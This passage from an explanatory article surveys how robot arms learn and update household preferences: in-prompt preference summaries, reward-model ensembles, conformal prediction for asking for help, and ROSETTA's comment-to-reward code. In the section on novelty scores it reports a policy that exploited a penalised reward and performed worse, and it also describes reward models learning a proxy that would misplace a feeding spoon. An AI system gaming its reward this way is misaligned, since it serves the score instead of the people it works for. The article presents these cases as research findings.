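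*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model follows safety instructions and detects people significantly better than the previous version. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That would rule out using them for the coffee arm in a care home if a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

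General knowledge can't tell a robot what a particular household prefers, but it may help the robot apply those preferences to new tasks. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF). A person tells the robot what they dislike, or rearranges the objects afterwards. A language model summarises this feedback as a preference, such as "I prefer everything to be laid flat", and keeps it in its prompt for later tasks, without any change to its weights. When the prompt fills up, the model condenses the specific preferences into more general ones.

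Li and colleagues tested the method mostly in simulation, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, as the planner. In tests with plain boxes and cylinders, learning from examples in the prompt raised the score for applying a preference to a new scene from 67 to 85. With everyday objects, the score rose only from 89 to 93, perhaps because the model could already guess many sensible arrangements. As the number of objects grew, the planner made more logical errors and sometimes invented actions that the robot didn't have. The researchers also had a physical Franka arm tidy a table and apply an earlier preference to a new arrangement, but give no success rate for this demonstration.

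A preference put into words is easy to reuse, but the physical correction behind it can still fit several preferences. Someone who lifts a cup off a book may object to stacking, to wet cups near paper, or to that cup being out at all. The language model picks the most plausible summary, and if it is wrong, the robot will apply the mistake to every later task. However, the person can read the summary and correct it.

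### Noticing that a situation is new

A robot that could tell when a situation was unfamiliar could be cautious only then. One sign of this is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as described earlier. Suppose three models score a familiar path at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, but at 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6 when there is a lit candle on the table. With the candle there, the robot should slow down or ask.

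The models may all make the same mistake, though, as on the drawer task. Several models trained on the feeding attempts could all learn the signed distance and predict with high confidence that the best place for the spoon is behind the person's head.

Another method is conformal prediction, which Mootz and colleagues used to set the thresholds of their safety filters. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses it to decide when a robot with a language-model planner should ask for help. The planner lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The developer collects past cases in which the correct action is known. Suppose the planner gave the correct action a probability of at least 0.2 in 90% of those cases. The robot then keeps every action that reaches 0.2, and acts without asking only if exactly one remains.

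| "Put the cup away" | Dishwasher | Cupboard | Bin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is visibly dirty | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Use the dishwasher |
| The cup might be clean | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Ask which the person wants |

The set of remaining actions will include the correct one about 90% of the time, even if the planner's confidence scores are inaccurate. Inaccurate scores just leave more actions in the set, so the robot asks more often. But as with the filters, the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the past cases. If the arm moves to a home where people keep dirty cups for a craft project, the planner may still give the dishwasher 0.85, and the robot will act without asking. The 90% is also an average, like the filters' overall miss rate, so it can hide a rare and dangerous exception.

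Asking the model whether it is sure has similar limits. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a model checks its own answer, the reliability of that check adds uncertainty. Jindal and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning can make models more overconfident in wrong answers, although it generally reduced the number of broken limits in their own tests. Developers have also rarely measured whether models signal doubt before a bad decision. Parada (2026) describes one exception, the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

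A novelty score can also fail if developers train a policy to optimise it. Tien and colleagues used a second network to detect behaviour that differed from the reward model's training data, and added a penalty for that behaviour to the reward. The policy exploited the combined score, and its true performance got even worse. It therefore seems safer to use novelty warnings to stop the robot or prompt a question than to include them in the reward, just as it is safer to keep other learned scores out of training.

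A camera-based warning that detects unfamiliar scenes doesn't reliably detect danger. It may go off for a mug in a new colour, although nothing important has changed. It can also miss a change that matters, which is worse. If a doctor has told someone since yesterday not to drink before an operation, the glass of water on their bedside table still looks the same, so the warning would not go off.

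### When the person changes

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's reward stays the same. But someone may want the arm to bring coffee quickly on a workday morning and to move slowly and quietly in the evening. If they push it towards 0.6 metres per second in the morning and 0.2 in the evening, a robot that ignores the time will settle at about 0.4, which is too slow for the morning and too fast for the evening. This is the hidden-context problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied in groups, but here the conflicting preferences come from one person.

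Adding the time of day to the reward model's inputs would fix this example, but the model could then learn from a new coincidence. If the person wants a slow arm when they are tired, and they are usually tired in the evening, the robot could learn to slow down in the evening. It would then move too fast on the morning after a bad night.

When the change is lasting, the robot should instead let old feedback fade. Suppose it moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new correction. With a fraction of 0.1, it takes seven consistent corrections to get a little over halfway to the person's new preference, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With a fraction of 0.5, one correction gets it halfway, but one careless push also moves the estimate halfway towards the wrong value. No single fraction suits both a person recovering from a stroke, whose needs change every week, and a person with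 stable habits and a shaky hand.

The robot has less to guess if people say what they now want. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, turns each comment in everyday language into a new reward. After watching a simulated arm, a person might write "go slower, that's stressful to watch". One language model uses the robot's last attempt and the person's earlier comments to identify what the comment refers to, then divides the new goal into stages. Another writes the reward as code. Reinforcement learning then trains new policies on several versions of the code, and the person chooses the policy they like best.

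The researchers collected 116 comments in 35 sequences of two to four, and later comments could add to earlier ones or contradict them. People were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the comments, and the policies achieved the goals in the code 87% of the time on average. Satisfaction improved about as often after fourth comments (89.5%) as after first comments (90%). The team also tested four two-comment sequences on a physical arm that stacked and arranged cubes, using policies trained in simulation. The arm succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after the first comment and 80% after the second.

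Policies that succeeded at a task did not always satisfy the person. When a comment had unusual wording, the system could return nearly the same reward as before, and the resulting policy succeeded at a goal the person had just rejected. In another case, someone asked the arm to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. They chose a policy that pushed the ball gently but never reached the target over others that reliably picked the ball up and placed it there. Their comment hadn't made clear that they cared more about the pushing than the position.

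Writing the reward as code helps when a person's wishes change, because a developer can see which line a new comment altered and restore the old one. But ROSETTA adapts only when the person comments, and it trains a new policy after every comment, which is slow for someone who wants the arm to move more gently now. Its tests don't cover people whose wishes change without their saying so. A robot in a care home would often meet such people, and it could reasonably ask from time to time whether old preferences still hold, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were out of date.
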